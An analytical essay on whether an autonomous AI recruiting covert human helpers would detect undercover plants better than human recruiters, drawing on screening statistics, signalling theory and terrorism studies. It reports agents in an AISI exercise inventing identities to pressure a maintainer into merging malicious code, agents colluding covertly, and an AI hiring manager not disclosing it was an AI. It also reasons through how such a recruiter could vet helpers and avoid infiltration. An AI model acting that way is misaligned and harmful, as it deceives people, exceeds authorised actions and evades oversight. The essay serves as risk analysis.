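# Would an AI recruiter detect undercover plants better or worse than human recruiters?

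## What a plant is and what good screening means

A plant is a person who poses as a willing recruit while working for someone else. Police forces send undercover officers into drug rings and extremist groups, intelligence services push double agents towards each other's recruiters, and newsrooms occasionally have reporters answer suspicious advertisements. Anyone who recruits people for secret work therefore has to screen newcomers, which means deciding whether they are plants before trusting them with anything.

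Whether an AI could detect plants has only recently become a practical question. By 2026 a few companies were letting AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as e-mail, web browsers and payment accounts) hire people for ordinary jobs, and safety researchers had begun to write about agents that might hire people for harmful ones. An AI recruiter is an AI system that finds, persuades and directs human helpers with no human running the operation. If one ever appears, its helpers will be one of its weak points, because any of them might be an undercover officer, an informant or a journalist. Better screening would be worse for public safety, because almost everyone except the recruiter benefits when a plant gets in.

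### Four kinds of plant

The clearest example of a plant is an undercover officer with a cover identity, which is an invented life story and any supporting documents and records. Nearly everything the officer presents at recruitment is false, from name to motive. Undercover journalists are also plants, though they usually have a less detailed cover and less training.

An informant who already belongs to the group, or to the circle of acquaintances it recruits from, is harder to find. This person reports to someone outside the group, but their name, history and friends are genuine. Only their allegiance is false, so checking their biography turns up nothing. If the group's members bring in newcomers, the informant can also help other plants get in.

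A genuine recruit who turns later has no lie to hide at the start. The person means to help and does help, then starts reporting to someone else because of an arrest, a threat, an offer of money or a change of heart.

The fabricator only wants money. He invents access he does not have, or results he never achieved, and sells them. He is not strictly a plant, since he works only for himself, but he belongs in this discussion because recruiters meet him among the same candidates, telling much the same lie about being willing and able. He mostly does harm through bad information and wasted pay, though he may well sell real secrets too if he gets any.

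Screening at entry relies on finding something false, so it is most useful when the applicant is an officer or a fabricator. It is weak against informants and can't detect someone who turns after being hired. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed, for the US government, the machine that records heart rate and similar signals while a person answers questions. It points out that testing people before hiring them means inferring future conduct from past conduct, often of a quite different kind. For example, an applicant's past drug use has to stand in for a future willingness to reveal classified information. The review found no plausible theory linking the two, and no evidence for one.

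Between 1940 and 1994 the United States charged 139 of its citizens with spying. Many of them were low-level personnel who needed money and naively tried to sell secrets, according to a study by Taylor and Snow that the National Research Council cites. Presumably a good number had nothing to hide when they were hired. Catching someone who turns six months into the job requires monitoring employees after they are hired. Any claim that a screener "catches 80% of plants" can therefore refer only to people who were already lying when they applied.

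### Which human recruiters?

Human recruiters work in at least three quite different ways, and an AI could easily beat one sort and lose to another.

An intelligence officer who meets sources in person has the most information for judging them. He can spend months on one person, seeing how that person lives and reacts when a plan changes at short notice. His agency also provides files, colleagues whose job is to doubt his sources, and in some services a polygraph examiner. But he can give this kind of attention to only a handful of people.

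A clandestine group, such as a criminal organisation or an underground political cell, seldom has files or trained examiners. It admits people through personal ties, such as family, childhood friendship or time served together in prison. A trusted member usually has to vouch for a newcomer, and may be punished severely if the newcomer proves false. Much of the group's protection comes from the fact that strangers cannot apply, so few plants are ever considered for membership. This also makes the group grow slowly, and it offers little defence against a member's relative who has become an informant.

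The remote handler is a human who recruits and directs people only through messages, such as on Telegram. He takes candidates from any source and often wants disposable recruits who do one or two jobs, know little and get no protection afterwards.

An AI recruiter would work under almost the same conditions as a remote handler. It would communicate by text, and perhaps by voice, with candidates who could be anywhere and whom it would never meet in person. The fairest test of AI against human recruiters uses the same channel for both, so comparing the AI with a remote handler best isolates screening skill. Comparing it with an officer or a clandestine group would instead test whether an AI could run the kind of long, close operation that today needs an intelligence service or a network of old friends. An AI could screen better than a Telegram handler and still screen far worse than a competent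 officer.

### How near the AI recruiter is in 2026

AI agents already carry out every step of open hiring. Andon Labs puts AI agents in charge of small businesses to see what happens, and Fortune (2026) reported that the lead agent at its café filled a barista's job itself. The agent posted the listings, screened the résumés, held the phone interviews and made the offers. At the company's San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna advertised on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist, interviewed applicants over Google Meet with its camera off and hired two full-time staff. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, drawing on NBC News, reports that when an applicant asked about the camera, Luna replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face."

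According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI, and it offered some people work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. That is very little time to judge a stranger, but a shop has no particular reason to look for plants, so the short calls are weak evidence of how well an agent could detect them if it tried.

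Luna is also not an AI recruiter in the full sense, because Andon Labs formally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Humans reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker.

An open marketplace removes some of that supervision. RentAHuman.ai, launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post paid tasks for people and holds the payment in escrow until the job is done. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 postings visible on one day that month. Of these, 99 had come in through software connections and the rest through the ordinary website. Some postings were for help with credential fraud, impersonation or getting past login checks, and the median price across the whole marketplace was $25 per worker. Attackers can search for workers there with a few lines of code. Mehta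 and Deshkumar observe that attackers who need human help have usually had to find it through slow channels such as dark-web forums, encrypted messaging or personal networks.

None of those 99 postings proves that an AI was acting alone. A person can hold the software key, or sit behind the agent and approve each step. Mehta and Deshkumar found suggestive cases, including an account bearing the name of a coding assistant that posted pieces of its own work, and they could not rule out a human operator in any of them. The people doing the jobs are worse placed still. The platform's own label described the poster as human in 300 of the 303 records, including every one that came through software, so a worker has no reliable way to tell who the employer is. (The nearest thing to a plant in the study is one of its authors, who applied for a trivial task, followed an Instagram page as instructed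 and sent in a screenshot. Nobody ever accepted the application or paid for the work.)

Legal scholars have started to work out what follows if the employer is a criminal scheme. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that an agent with a payment card and an account on a freelancing site can already get physical jobs done, and that "taskers" might become unwitting helpers in a crime, not knowing whom the task serves or what it is for. Krook treats agents hiring humans as an existing fact and an agent that plans and staffs a whole crime as something that could come soon. The real criminal case he cites falls far short of that. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot companion that he meant to kill the Queen, got encouragement in reply, and went to a royal residence with a crossbow. The judge found that the encouragement was part of the reason he did so. But Chail already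 had the plan, and the chatbot neither sought him out nor gave him a task.

The case closest to covert persuasion by an agent acting without orders became public in August 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the worst sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

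The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and some of the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI cannot say how far the agent believed the exercise was fictional, though Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that the agent at one point carried on after noting that it was on "real GitHub". Outside experts disagreed about what the episode meant. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute attributed it to the people who set it up ("You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks"), while Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thought it should be taken extremely seriously because several developers' models behave in similar ways.

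In this incident, the AI was the impostor, using cover identities to pose as a helpful contributor, and a human screener had to decide whether to let it in. The incident is evidence that an agent will invent people to win someone's trust, but it doesn't show whether an agent can tell when somebody is doing the same to it.

As of October 2026, there is no documented case of an AI running a covert network of human helpers. The secret cooperation on record is among AI agents. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's agents used an internal software store as a message board for weeks to swap exploits, credentials and assignments. The lack of cases involving human helpers is some evidence against such networks, since hundreds of researchers and reporters are now looking. That evidence is limited, because a successful covert network would stay out of the news, and workers on a marketplace like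 RentAHuman could not report an AI employer even if they had one. The conclusions below about AI recruiters are therefore inferred from related evidence, and they depend on what the screener is asked to do.

### Two errors, and what they cost

A screener makes a false acceptance by taking on a plant and a false rejection by turning away a genuine recruit. The number of each depends on the screener and on the base rate, the share of plants among all who come forward.

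Suppose 1,000 candidates come forward and 20 of them are plants, a base rate of 2%. The screener catches 80% of the plants and wrongly rejects 10% of the genuine candidates. It stops 16 plants and lets 4 through, and it turns away 98 of the 980 genuine candidates. The recruiter ends up with 886 candidates, 4 of them plants.

Now build a network of 100 from those admitted. Each member has about a 0.45% chance (4 in 886) of being a plant, and the chance that the network contains at least one is

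$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{4}{886}\right)^{100} \approx 36\%.$$

(Drawing 100 of these 886 people without putting anyone back gives 38%, which doesn't change the conclusion.) With no screening the figure would be 87%, so this screener helps a lot but still leaves the recruiter with a risk of more than one in three. At the same quality of screening, a network of 10 has about a 4% chance of containing a plant and a network of 1,000 has a 99% chance. These figures probably understate the risk, since genuine recruits lose interest and drift off while an officer on assignment keeps answering messages.

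The example also shows why a single accuracy figure is nearly useless. This screener judges 898 of the 1,000 candidates correctly, about 90%. A recruiter who accepts everyone judges 980 correctly, or 98%, but catches no plants. Lie-detection studies that report only the percentage of correct answers, usually on a sample that is half liars, therefore don't show whether the method should be used to screen recruits. Deciding that requires both error rates and a guess at the base rate.

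One also needs to know what the errors cost. Screening pays when the harm it prevents exceeds the help it throws away:

share of plants × share caught × loss per plant > share genuine × share wrongly rejected × value per recruit.

In the example, the left side is 0.02 × 0.80 × the loss per plant, and the right side is 0.98 × 0.10 × the value per recruit. Screening is therefore better than letting everyone in only if the loss per plant is more than 6.1 times the value per recruit. The 6.1 is 98 divided by 16, the number of genuine people the screener turns away for each plant it stops.

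The National Research Council committee called this ratio the false positive index, and its calculations are the best-known demonstration of how a low base rate makes even a good test much less useful. The committee imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the research supported. Set to catch 8 of the 10 spies, the test would also fail 1,598 loyal employees, according to the National Research Council summary. Set to reduce false positives, it would fail only 39 loyal employees but pass 8 of the spies, making it almost useless for finding spies even though it would classify over 99.5% of people correctly.

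If a polygraph screened 10,000 employees, 20 of them serious violators, and caught 16 of the 20, it would match the imaginary screener above, which caught 16 of 20 in a crowd of 1,000. But it would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, compared with 98 in the smaller crowd. Most of the increase comes from screening more innocent people, and the rest from the polygraph's higher false alarm rate, about 16% against 10% in the example.

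The committee found that the base rate, the share of guilty people among those tested, matters much more than the quality of the test. The table compares the example's screener with two hypothetical tests from the report's appendix, published by the National Academies Press. The accuracy index runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1.0 (perfect). Each entry is the number of genuine people rejected for every plant caught. Screening is worthwhile only if the harm a plant does is more than that many times the value of a genuine recruit.

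| Share of plants among candidates | Example's screener (catches 80%, wrongly rejects 10%) | Good test (index 0.90, catches 50%) | Poor test (index 0.60, catches 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 125 | 70 | 545 |
| 1 in 100 | 12 | 7.0 | 54 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.1 | 0.63 | 4.9 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Going from the poor test to the good one improves the ratio about eightfold, while going from a crowd with one plant in a thousand to one in which half are plants improves it roughly a thousandfold. For a test with an index of 0.80 that catches half the deceivers, the National Research Council put the chance that a flagged person is deceptive at 81% when half of those tested are deceptive, and at 0.4% when one in a thousand is.

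The committee warned that its curves rest on a simple model and cautioned against taking the exact values literally, though it expected the orders of magnitude to hold. It also said that its conclusions apply to any diagnostic procedure of similar accuracy, so they would apply to an AI that only reads messages if its judgement of candidates is about as accurate as a polygraph's.

This helps explain why a clandestine group insists on personal ties. Vouching keeps plants out of the applicant pool, and the size of the pool hardly matters to a group that wants six reliable people. An AI that advertises to the world lets anyone into the pool and has no personal contacts who can vouch for them.

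### What the rule looks like from the AI's side

Nobody knows how many plants would come forward to an AI recruiter. The National Research Council committee conceded that actual base rates are never known for any screening situation. It could say only that the rate of major security threats in US security agencies was almost certainly far below 1%. A recruiter for illegal work should expect a higher rate, because police aim plants at suspected criminals. An open marketplace such as RentAHuman, which claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, would lower the rate by mixing a few officers with a great many people who just want to earn $25. The rate would also change over time. Once police forces believed that AI recruiters existed, they would look for the advertisements, but a recruiter with a reputation for catching plants might deter some of them. The committee included this deterrent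 effect in its outline of a cost-benefit analysis, treating the chance that a spy is present as dependent on how strict the screening is.

A recruit is probably worth little to the recruiter, which favours strict screening. A recruiter who wrongly rejects someone loses only the effort of finding a replacement, which can be much less than the value of that person's work. Mehta and Deshkumar counted 50,953 applications for their 303 postings, with a median of 29 for each. A recruiter with 29 applicants for one errand can turn away half of them on a bad feeling and lose very little. The National Research Council committee made a similar distinction between applicants and staff. It held that a false alarm does far less harm before hiring than after, when the employer loses skills that the person learned on the job. The committee made an exception for posts that need something rare, which would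 apply to an AI that needs a chemist or a bank insider.

The rule also leaves out the cost of screening each candidate, which belongs on the right-hand side. For an intelligence officer, that cost is months of salary, which limits how many people he can consider. For an AI holding a written conversation, the cost is small, so it can examine everyone who applies. This is one advantage it has over every human recruiter, whatever the quality of its judgement.

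The remaining quantity is the loss per plant, which the committee called the hardest estimate to make even for ordinary spies. It noted that spies range from people who do virtually no harm to people who give away agents and invaluable technical secrets. The range for an AI recruiter would be at least as wide. One officer who works out that the employer is a machine could get the whole system shut down, a risk no human handler faces in quite that form. At the other end, a plant who has carried one parcel between two addresses and knows nothing else may cause the loss of only that parcel.

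## Tests of loyalty that need a meeting

An AI recruiter's obvious handicap is that it can't meet anyone. Recruiters, the argument goes, can screen reliably only by looking for evidence that a genuine recruit can give and an impostor can't. Most of that evidence is visible only in person or through people who already know the newcomer. An AI has access to neither, so it has to judge strangers on evidence anyone could produce. On this argument, it will take on more plants than a human recruiter who goes to meetings and knows people.

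A well-developed theory supports the claim about costly signs, but the claim that they require a meeting rests mainly on one careful study of one group, and some later groups have recruited without meeting anybody. Whether an AI could observe recruits, or find someone to vouch for them, depends on whom it can hire.

### What makes a sign costly

A recruiter wants to know whether a newcomer is loyal but cannot observe loyalty directly. Diego Gambetta, a sociologist who has studied the Sicilian mafia, described the general problem in Social Science Bites' *Diego Gambetta on Signaling Theory* (2021): "The things that we are interested in are not written on our foreheads." The economist Michael Spence had formalised the problem for employers, who cannot see how productive a job applicant will be, and the biologist Amotz Zahavi reached a similar idea about animals at roughly the same time. The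 solution, according to *Signalling theory* by the Italian research laboratory LABSS, is to believe only actions that would-be fakers could not take.

Put more exactly, suppose that acceptance is worth $b_{\text{genuine}}$ to a genuine recruit and $b_{\text{plant}}$ to a plant and the plant's employer, and that giving the sign costs them $k_{\text{genuine}}$ and $k_{\text{plant}}$. The sign separates the two when

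$$k_{\text{genuine}} \le b_{\text{genuine}} \quad \text{and} \quad k_{\text{plant}} > b_{\text{plant}}.$$

Enthusiastic talk doesn't distinguish plants from loyal recruits, because a plant can offer it without giving anything up. An ordeal so harsh that loyal recruits quit doesn't work either. Even a test that demands a lot from everyone can be useless, because the plant's employer usually bears the burden. A six-month wait takes six months of a volunteer's life, but a police force only has to pay one officer's salary for that time, which it may consider worthwhile.

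Gambetta and the economist Michael Bacharach worked out the consequences for trust. In their approach, as *The recruiter's dilemma* (Hegghammer, 2013) describes it, the recruiter has two uncertainties. He doesn't know whether the newcomer has the qualities he wants, so he looks for visible signs of them. He also doesn't know whether the signs are real, because impostors learn what recruiters look for and copy it. Features that a person was born with or acquired through his way of life are usually harder to copy than clothes, gestures or statements. How much harder depends heavily on the place, so no list of good signs works everywhere.

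Demanding signs that are hard to fake also leads recruiters to reject genuine recruits. Gambetta studied taxi drivers in Belfast and New York, who must decide within seconds whether a stranger is a safe passenger. He told Social Science Bites that in New York even Black drivers would not pick up young Black people, for whom proving that they were real passengers had become too difficult and complicated. A genuine recruit with an unusual life story would have the same trouble convincing a suspicious recruiter.

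All this treats the plants as a fixed group, when in fact both sides adapt. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, built a model of that, with examples such as minors with fake driving licences and IRA members posing as civilians. In the model, a person who lacks some valued property can pretend to have it. The target sees a plausible candidate and can pay a cost $d$ to investigate. An investigation misses an impostor with probability $p$, and every impostor who gets through costs the target $l$. Investigating therefore saves $l(1-p)$ whenever the candidate turns out to be an impostor, and it is worth doing when the share of impostors among plausible candidates is above

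$$\beta^* = \frac{d}{l(1-p)}.$$

Over a wide middle range, the share of impostors settles at $\beta^*$. When the share is higher, targets investigate more and pretending becomes less worthwhile, and when it is lower, they investigate less and more people try. The value of $\beta^*$ depends only on the target's costs and skill, not on how badly the impostors want to get in.

The formula shows how much an AI gains because conversation takes it so little effort. In an invented example, a plant would do 10,000 units of damage. A human officer who spends 100 units on an investigation and catches 80% of plants should investigate only if more than 1.25% of candidates are plants. An AI that spends 1 unit and catches 20% should investigate if more than 0.05% are. The AI should therefore investigate nearly everyone, even though it is a much worse investigator.

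Once a target investigates everyone, though, the number of impostors depends on what happens to them. In Fearon's notation, an impostor who is certain to face investigation expects

$$pv - (1-p)c - e,$$

where $v$ is the gain from passing, $c$ the cost of getting caught and $e$ the effort of pretending. A clandestine group that catches an undercover officer in a private house may kill him. An AI that catches one stops answering his messages. With $c$ near zero and $p$ at 80%, nearly any police force that wants to try will find it worthwhile. A face-to-face meeting makes lying dangerous, besides letting the recruiter see the newcomer, and an AI that became extremely good at judging people from a distance would still have no equivalent of the danger. (Fearon assumes for convenience that investigators never mistake a genuine candidate for an impostor. That is unrealistic for screening, where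 false rejections can be the larger expense, so the model is better at explaining how many plants will try than at saying whether screening pays.)

### How al-Qaeda's Saudi branch chose its members

The best evidence that real recruiters follow this logic is Hegghammer's study of al-Qaeda on the Arabian Peninsula, which fought the Saudi state between 2002 and 2006. Hegghammer, then at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, chose the group partly because it was far weaker than the state and so had good reason to fear infiltration. It had also published a lot. He had all its known output, including 52 magazine issues, 26 statements, 60 theological treatises and 18 films, and he added interviews with captured members that had appeared on Saudi television and in newspapers. The most useful texts were biographies of dead fighters, which often told how each man had joined.

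From these he listed 260 people, including a core sample of the 69 most active and best-known fighters, for whom less information was missing. He had gathered the material for an earlier study of why people joined, so he is less likely to have selected cases to suit a theory about recruiters.

Recruiters and newcomers mostly met at social gatherings in private homes and at private lectures by radical preachers. Newcomers needed a connection to get in, the police could not see inside, and an impostor would have been outnumbered. Recruiters then screened newcomers in three stages, which Hegghammer calls initial evaluation, probing and costly induction.

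At initial evaluation the recruiter relied on what he could observe with little effort from either side. This mainly helped him rule people out, since plenty of ordinary Saudis would have passed. Probing meant getting the newcomer to talk about the past he claimed. An impostor could learn any single fact, but he would have struggled to show broad, consistent knowledge unless he had lived that past or spent so long among people who had that they already trusted him. Hegghammer thinks an evening or two of talk might have been enough.

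A good impostor could still pass all of these checks, so the group withheld its operations and sensitive information until after a demanding induction. Recruits took part in clandestine activity that demanded more of them the longer they stayed, and the most reliable version required them to live with the group full time. This sequence added certainty, and it saved effort because the group used its most demanding test only on the few people who had passed the easier ones.

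Earlier fighting abroad was the most important sign, and at least 38 of the 69 (55%) had it. It was hard to acquire and very hard to fake. Those without it could rely on someone to vouch for them, and recruiters probably trusted a newcomer vouched for by a veteran about as much as the veteran himself. At least 14 of the 69 had been in prison. Hegghammer infers that the group accepted the risk that police were watching these men because it valued their reliability more.

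Hegghammer found no evidence that the group recruited anyone over the internet, even though it ran websites, put e-mail addresses in its magazines and had members on radical forums. Its leaders apologised in print for being unable to accept online offers to join, and told the volunteers to form their own cells. Hegghammer's explanation is that "talk is cheap and cyber-talk is cheaper". He rejects the alternative that the group feared online tracking, since it used the internet for everything else.

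That last step is weaker than the rest. Posting a magazine and then vanishing carries a different risk from talking for weeks with a stranger who may be a policeman, and a group could sensibly do one and avoid the other. If fear of tracking was part of the reason, the finding is less useful as evidence of whether a remote recruiter can judge people. An AI would not share that fear, because it can't be arrested.

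The study has other limits, some of which Hegghammer acknowledges. It covers one group in one country and has no first-person accounts from the group's recruiters of how they recruited, so he infers their reasoning from who got in and what the biographies praise. There is almost no record of people who failed the screening. Veterans may make up 55% of the core sample partly because they were keener or better at fighting, and so more likely to become well known, although Hegghammer notes that most Saudi veterans had no wish to fight at home.

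The study shows what a group under pressure thought was worth checking, which is decent evidence because mistakes could be fatal. Its main limitation here is that it doesn't measure how many infiltrators got in, so it gives no false acceptance rate to compare with an AI's.

Hegghammer looked at recruitment manuals that circulated among jihadists online. One listed fourteen qualities that a member should have but did not explain how to recognise them. He takes this as evidence that knowledge of signs is local and hard to generalise. Language models learn mostly from text, so they are most likely to lack the knowledge that recruiters never wrote down. However, Hegghammer himself reconstructed a good deal of that knowledge from published documents.

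### Recruiting people nobody has met

If reliable recruitment needed a meeting, groups under threat of infiltration should be unable to recruit reliably without one. This was roughly true for some years. *Interpersonal Trust on Jihadi Internet Forums*, a later chapter by the same author, reports high distrust and little direct recruitment on Arabic-language forums between 2006 and 2011. Trust fell further as police activity on the forums grew. By 2014 people still used them for propaganda and argument, but hardly for recruiting or planning.

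Governments encouraged the distrust. Hegghammer said in a talk covered by the Yale Daily News that government agents had posed as jihadists online and drawn radicals into plots that ended in arrest, which alarmed the forums' recruiters. He recommended spreading distrust as a cheap alternative to tracking everyone. Efstathios Kalyvas, who directed a research programme on political violence, replied that the internet could still be a first level of contact.

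The forum study also found that a little trust survived, helped by reputation systems and a few fairly reliable signs that involved spending time. A recruiter can observe online how much time someone spends, and an AI can keep observing for long periods. But police officers can spend that time on salary, so this test screens out fabricators and casual journalists better than it does police.

Islamic State later recruited online on a larger scale. *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* counts 38 domestic plots and attacks inspired by the group between March 2014 and March 2017, of which at least eight (21%) involved digital contact with its recruiters. A wider count in the same paper gives 14 known American cases involving 19 people. Some of these recruiters directed plots and others only encouraged them. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks,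 most supporters who worked with the group's "virtual planners" had never met them.

So a group can recruit remotely, but these planners' success is weak evidence that it can also screen remotely, because they had little need to. Someone in Ohio who takes encouragement from a planner in Syria learns no names or addresses, so if he turns out to be an informant, the planner has lost only some time. Like the employer of a disposable recruit, the planners had limited the harm a plant could do. Published cases can't show how well they could spot one, since a planner who quietly dropped a suspicious contact would not appear in any count of plots.

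Islamic State's foreign fighters, by contrast, travelled to its territory and joined in person. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Caliphate's Global Workforce* analyses more than 4,600 personnel records, most of them from 2013 and 2014. HSToday reports from the same files that the vast majority of foreign recruits were new to armed jihad, so most lacked the experience that mattered most to the Saudi branch. Islamic State wanted tens of thousands of fighters and couldn't insist on veterans, but it held territory where it could watch newcomers and punish liars. It also collected information about them, and *Newly Released ISIS Files*, which draws on 27 unusually long personnel forms, lists vetting for security concerns among the uses. The entry checks did not prevent a defector from leaking the files, which he said he had stolen from a senior commander.

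### The meeting at Khost

In December 2009 the CIA arranged to meet Humam Khalil al-Balawi, a doctor it regarded as one of its most promising sources on al-Qaeda. He had come to the agency through Jordanian intelligence, and no CIA officer had met him. When he arrived at the agency's base in Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, he blew himself up and killed seven of its people.

The CIA's internal review concluded that the agency had not fully vetted the man or taken sufficient precautions, according to a message to staff from Leon Panetta, then its director, printed in full in Washingtonian's *CIA Releases Report on Deadly Afghanistan Bombing* (2010). The reviewers also noted that he had already supplied information that the agency had verified independently. That record seems to have contributed much to the failure. Fox News' *CIA Finds Widespread Security Shortcomings Led to Afghan Attack* reports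 that some officers suspected him about three weeks beforehand, and that others weighed the suspicion against the confirmed intelligence. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA ignored Jordanian intelligence before suicide bombing in Khost, Afghanistan*, a CIA officer also disregarded a warning from the Jordanians.

The New York Times' *Officer Failed to Warn C.I.A. Before Attack* (2010) reported that the base eased its normal procedures because officers thought he was reliable, so nobody screened him at the perimeter and a large group came out to greet him. Panetta had said in January that security staff were about to search the attacker when he struck, according to ABC News' *As Victims Are Mourned, Panetta Says CIA Was About to Search Attacker* (2010). Charles Faddis, a former case officer who had held hundreds of such meetings in hostile places, told the Los Angeles Times (2010)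 that it was unthinkable not to search a source first, and that someone could have done it in the vehicle.

Khost is a standard example of human recruiters failing, but it doesn't quite prove that meeting people doesn't help, because the bomber struck before any conversation could test him. The CIA had misjudged him from a distance, based on what he had sent and who had introduced him. An AI recruiter would have to make that kind of judgement every time, so on this reading Khost is closer to evidence for the AI's handicap than against it.

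The costly sign itself failed in a way the theory explains. Accurate secret information about al-Qaeda looks like something only a real defector would hand over. But al-Qaeda could afford to give some away if it got a bomber into a CIA base in return, so for this impostor the cost of the sign was below the value of acceptance. Any recruiter who treats a run of good results as proof of loyalty, human or machine, faces the same difficulty with a plant whose employer is patient and rich. (Faked results are a separate problem.)

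The attack does show how dangerous meetings can be for the recruiter. The CIA wanted to see the man to learn more from him, and he killed its officers when they met. One of the 23 changes that Panetta approved created a special counterintelligence cell to vet high-risk, high-gain sources.

### Who runs the risk

A meeting can end in death, but the more usual danger is arrest. The Saudi group faced this early, when police raided a gathering in Riyadh in November 2002 where one of its ideologues was lecturing to new recruits. Hegghammer opens his article by noting that a recruiter who approaches strangers can be captured.

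Intelligence officers face a milder version of this risk. Thomas Mulligan, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, partly as a case officer in Latin America. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, he writes that the best outcome for an officer caught meeting an agent is expulsion, and the best outcome for the agent is prison. He expects AI to make such meetings harder, because cameras and automatic face recognition let a security service spot suspicious encounters without hiring hundreds of watchers.

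An AI recruiter risks none of this. It can talk to a thousand doubtful candidates, including a hundred it is nearly sure are police, and no officer can physically follow it afterward. A human recruiter would have to leave most of those candidates alone. Someone could still discover what the AI is and get it shut down, but talking to the wrong person would not lead to that unless the conversation gave something away.

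Recruits also have doubts about recruiters. After years of sting operations, a careful volunteer may well suspect that a recruiter he cannot see is the police. A human recruiter who turns up in person is taking a risk himself, which is some evidence that he is genuine. An AI can't offer that evidence, so some genuine volunteers will stay away, while plants, who want the contact, will not. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates with 20 plants, if half of the 980 genuine candidates stay away, the share of plants rises from 2% to about 3.9% before the AI has screened anyone.

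### An AI at the front door

Mulligan's article is the most direct discussion so far, by someone who has done the job, of what AI could do to vet human sources. He discusses only AI used by CIA officers. He says the article is about what people ought to do and makes few claims about current operations, and that the views are his own.

He starts with fabricators, who he thinks may already be using language models. He argues that few people have the wit and storytelling skill to invent a persona, sustain it with false reports for months and survive vetting. A model can supply the backstory and endless plausible material, and image generators can produce documents and photographs that once required an intelligence agency's help. This makes remote screening harder for everyone, and hardest for a recruiter that receives only messages and files.

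Mulligan's main idea for validating agents is observation. Human surveillance of a source in a hostile country is expensive and dangerous. Small AI-controlled drones could check more cheaply whether agents work where they claim, meet the people they mention and live as they say. He also cites a laboratory system that picks out liars from video with 98% accuracy, though he expects it to do worse in the field. A recruiter who can watch how somebody lives has less need for hard-to-fake signs that he is who he says. This also suggests that a recruiter needs some way of seeing the recruit's life from outside, but not strictly a body. But somebody has to launch and recover the drones, and Mulligan has in mind a CIA station with staff and a budget. An AI recruiter working alone would have to buy the service from people.

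Mulligan's proposal for walk-ins, people who turn up at an embassy and offer secrets, is closer to what an AI recruiter would do. Some of the most valuable agents began as walk-ins, but most walk-ins are deranged people, fabricators, or dangles, which are plants that another service sends to be recruited. Officers usually can't tell which kind they are meeting, and the risk of turning away a great source is too high, so they keep exposing themselves to dangerous people. Mulligan suggests that an AI should handle the first contact. He thinks current systems could already identify problematic walk-ins, whom staff without intelligence duties could then safely turn away. Sophisticated dangles might become detectable as the technology improves. At the least, the system would help officers weigh the risk of a face-to-face meeting.

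Mulligan reports no test of this. He expects today's AI to catch mostly confused or obviously false walk-ins, and says only that it may later catch dangles, who are the plants. The CIA could lose years of intelligence by turning away one real source. An AI hiring for errands mostly lacks that problem, so it could use a crude filter and accept the false rejections. But it could not follow Mulligan's design to the end, because his AI decides who gets to meet an officer, and the AI recruiter has no officer for them to meet.

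The second half of the article argues that meeting people will become more valuable as AI improves, partly because of deepfakes, which are convincing artificial audio, video and images. You can be confident that a friend who asks you for money face to face wants it, but a request by phone or e-mail is more likely to be a scam, so it is sensible to trust electronic messages less by default.

Another reason is persuasion. Mulligan treats any message as the sum of a part that tracks the truth and a part that is persuasion, and the listener hears only the total. The better people and machines get at persuasion, the less a message should change a rational listener's mind. Mulligan makes this argument in words, but a simple statistical model can illustrate it. If the two parts are independent and have equal variance, the listener should give the message about half the weight it would deserve if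 it were all truth. If persuasion has nine times the variance, the listener should give it a tenth. Mulligan's remaining reasons are that AI may undermine encryption, and that if humans ever lost control of an AI, they would need ways to communicate that it could not read.

An AI recruiter knows its recruits only through messages, so this discount applies to everything it knows about them. A human service that stops trusting messages can send somebody to meet the candidate. The AI can only ask for more messages, which the candidate may be writing with a language model. This part of the argument that AI recruiters are at a disadvantage seems to me stronger in 2026 than when Hegghammer made it, even though the recruiting AI has also improved.

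### Hiring someone to meet the recruit

An AI recruiter could pay someone to go to the meeting. Mulligan suggests something similar on a smaller scale in a footnote, where an AI surveillance system that needs someone to inspect a piece of rubbish or take a photograph could advertise the job to people nearby for a small fee. Through a marketplace like RentAHuman, an AI recruiter could hire observers in most cities.

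A paid stranger can report whether a building exists and perhaps whether somebody works there. He can't judge that person's loyalty, because even the Saudi recruiters needed long acquaintance and a shared past to do that. An informant's genuine biography would also pass any check a stranger could make.

The AI found the observer through messages, as it finds everyone, so he could be a plant, or he could have stayed at home and invented the report. Anyone the AI sends to check on him could deceive it in the same ways. Human groups also rely on members vouching for one another, but the first to vouch are founders who knew each other before anyone had a reason to infiltrate them, whereas in an AI's network the first is always a stranger whom the AI judged by text.

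The regress does not make observers worthless. Suppose the AI picks its observers from the candidates whom the imaginary screener accepted, about 0.45% of them plants. Suppose also that honest observers catch 80% of the remaining plants, while observers who are plants approve everyone. A plant then gets past a randomly chosen observer about 20.4% of the time, compared with 20% if all the observers were honest, so corrupt observers make little difference under these assumptions.

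The assumptions favor the AI, however. One might hope for an 80% catch rate from a skilled officer, but there is no reason to expect it from someone paid $25 for an errand. Plants also wouldn't be spread at random, because a police force with an officer among the observers would try to have him observe its other officers.

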